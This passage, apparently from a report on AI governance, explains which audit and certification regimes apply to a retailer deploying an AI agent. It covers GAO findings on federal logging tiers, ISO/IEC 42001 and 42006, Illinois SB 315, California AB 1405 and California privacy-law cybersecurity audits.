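Written requirements don't ensure compliance, however. The federal logging tiers came with detailed requirements and an August 2023 deadline for reaching the top tier. GAO reported in *Federal Agencies Made Progress, but Need to Fully Implement Incident Response Requirements* (2023) that only three of 23 agencies had met the deadline. Three others were in the basic tier and seventeen in the lowest. Agencies cited staff shortages and technical difficulties with logging. The shared requirements still let GAO count the agencies that fell short, which would have been much harder if each agency had defined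 good logging for itself.

### What the law requires, and of whom

Most deployers use AI security checklists because a customer, an insurer or their own board wants them to. ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard, sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to govern its AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these systems. It should make certificates from different bodies easier to compare, but it doesn't require anyone to get certified. The Cloud Security Alliance reported that Anthropic, Sierra and Zendesk were early to post ISO/IEC 42001 certificates in its registry.

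From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits of large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. A retailer that rents a model isn't a frontier developer, so these audits won't cover its prompts, tools or approvals. It may still benefit if the audits lead its model provider to keep better records or disclose more about incidents.

California's AB 1405 provides for a state registry of people and firms that audit AI systems, which could help a buyer check who produced an audit report. Registration is weak evidence that an auditor is competent, and a registry alone doesn't require a retailer to hire an auditor. The retailer's lawyer should confirm the measure's status and dates before a contract refers to it.

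General privacy law is more likely to apply to an ordinary deployer. California's privacy regulations require annual cybersecurity audits of businesses whose handling of personal data presents a significant risk, based on their revenue and the number of residents whose data they process. The largest must complete their first audit report by April 2028, and smaller ones have until 2029 or 2030. The audits cover log management and incident response, among other subjects, where these apply to the business. The regulations allow internal auditors if they are independent of the work they examine and report to an executive who doesn't run the cybersecurity programme. If the retailer sells to enough Californians, it could be legally required to have the systems around its agent audited, even though no AI law requires an audit of the agent itself.
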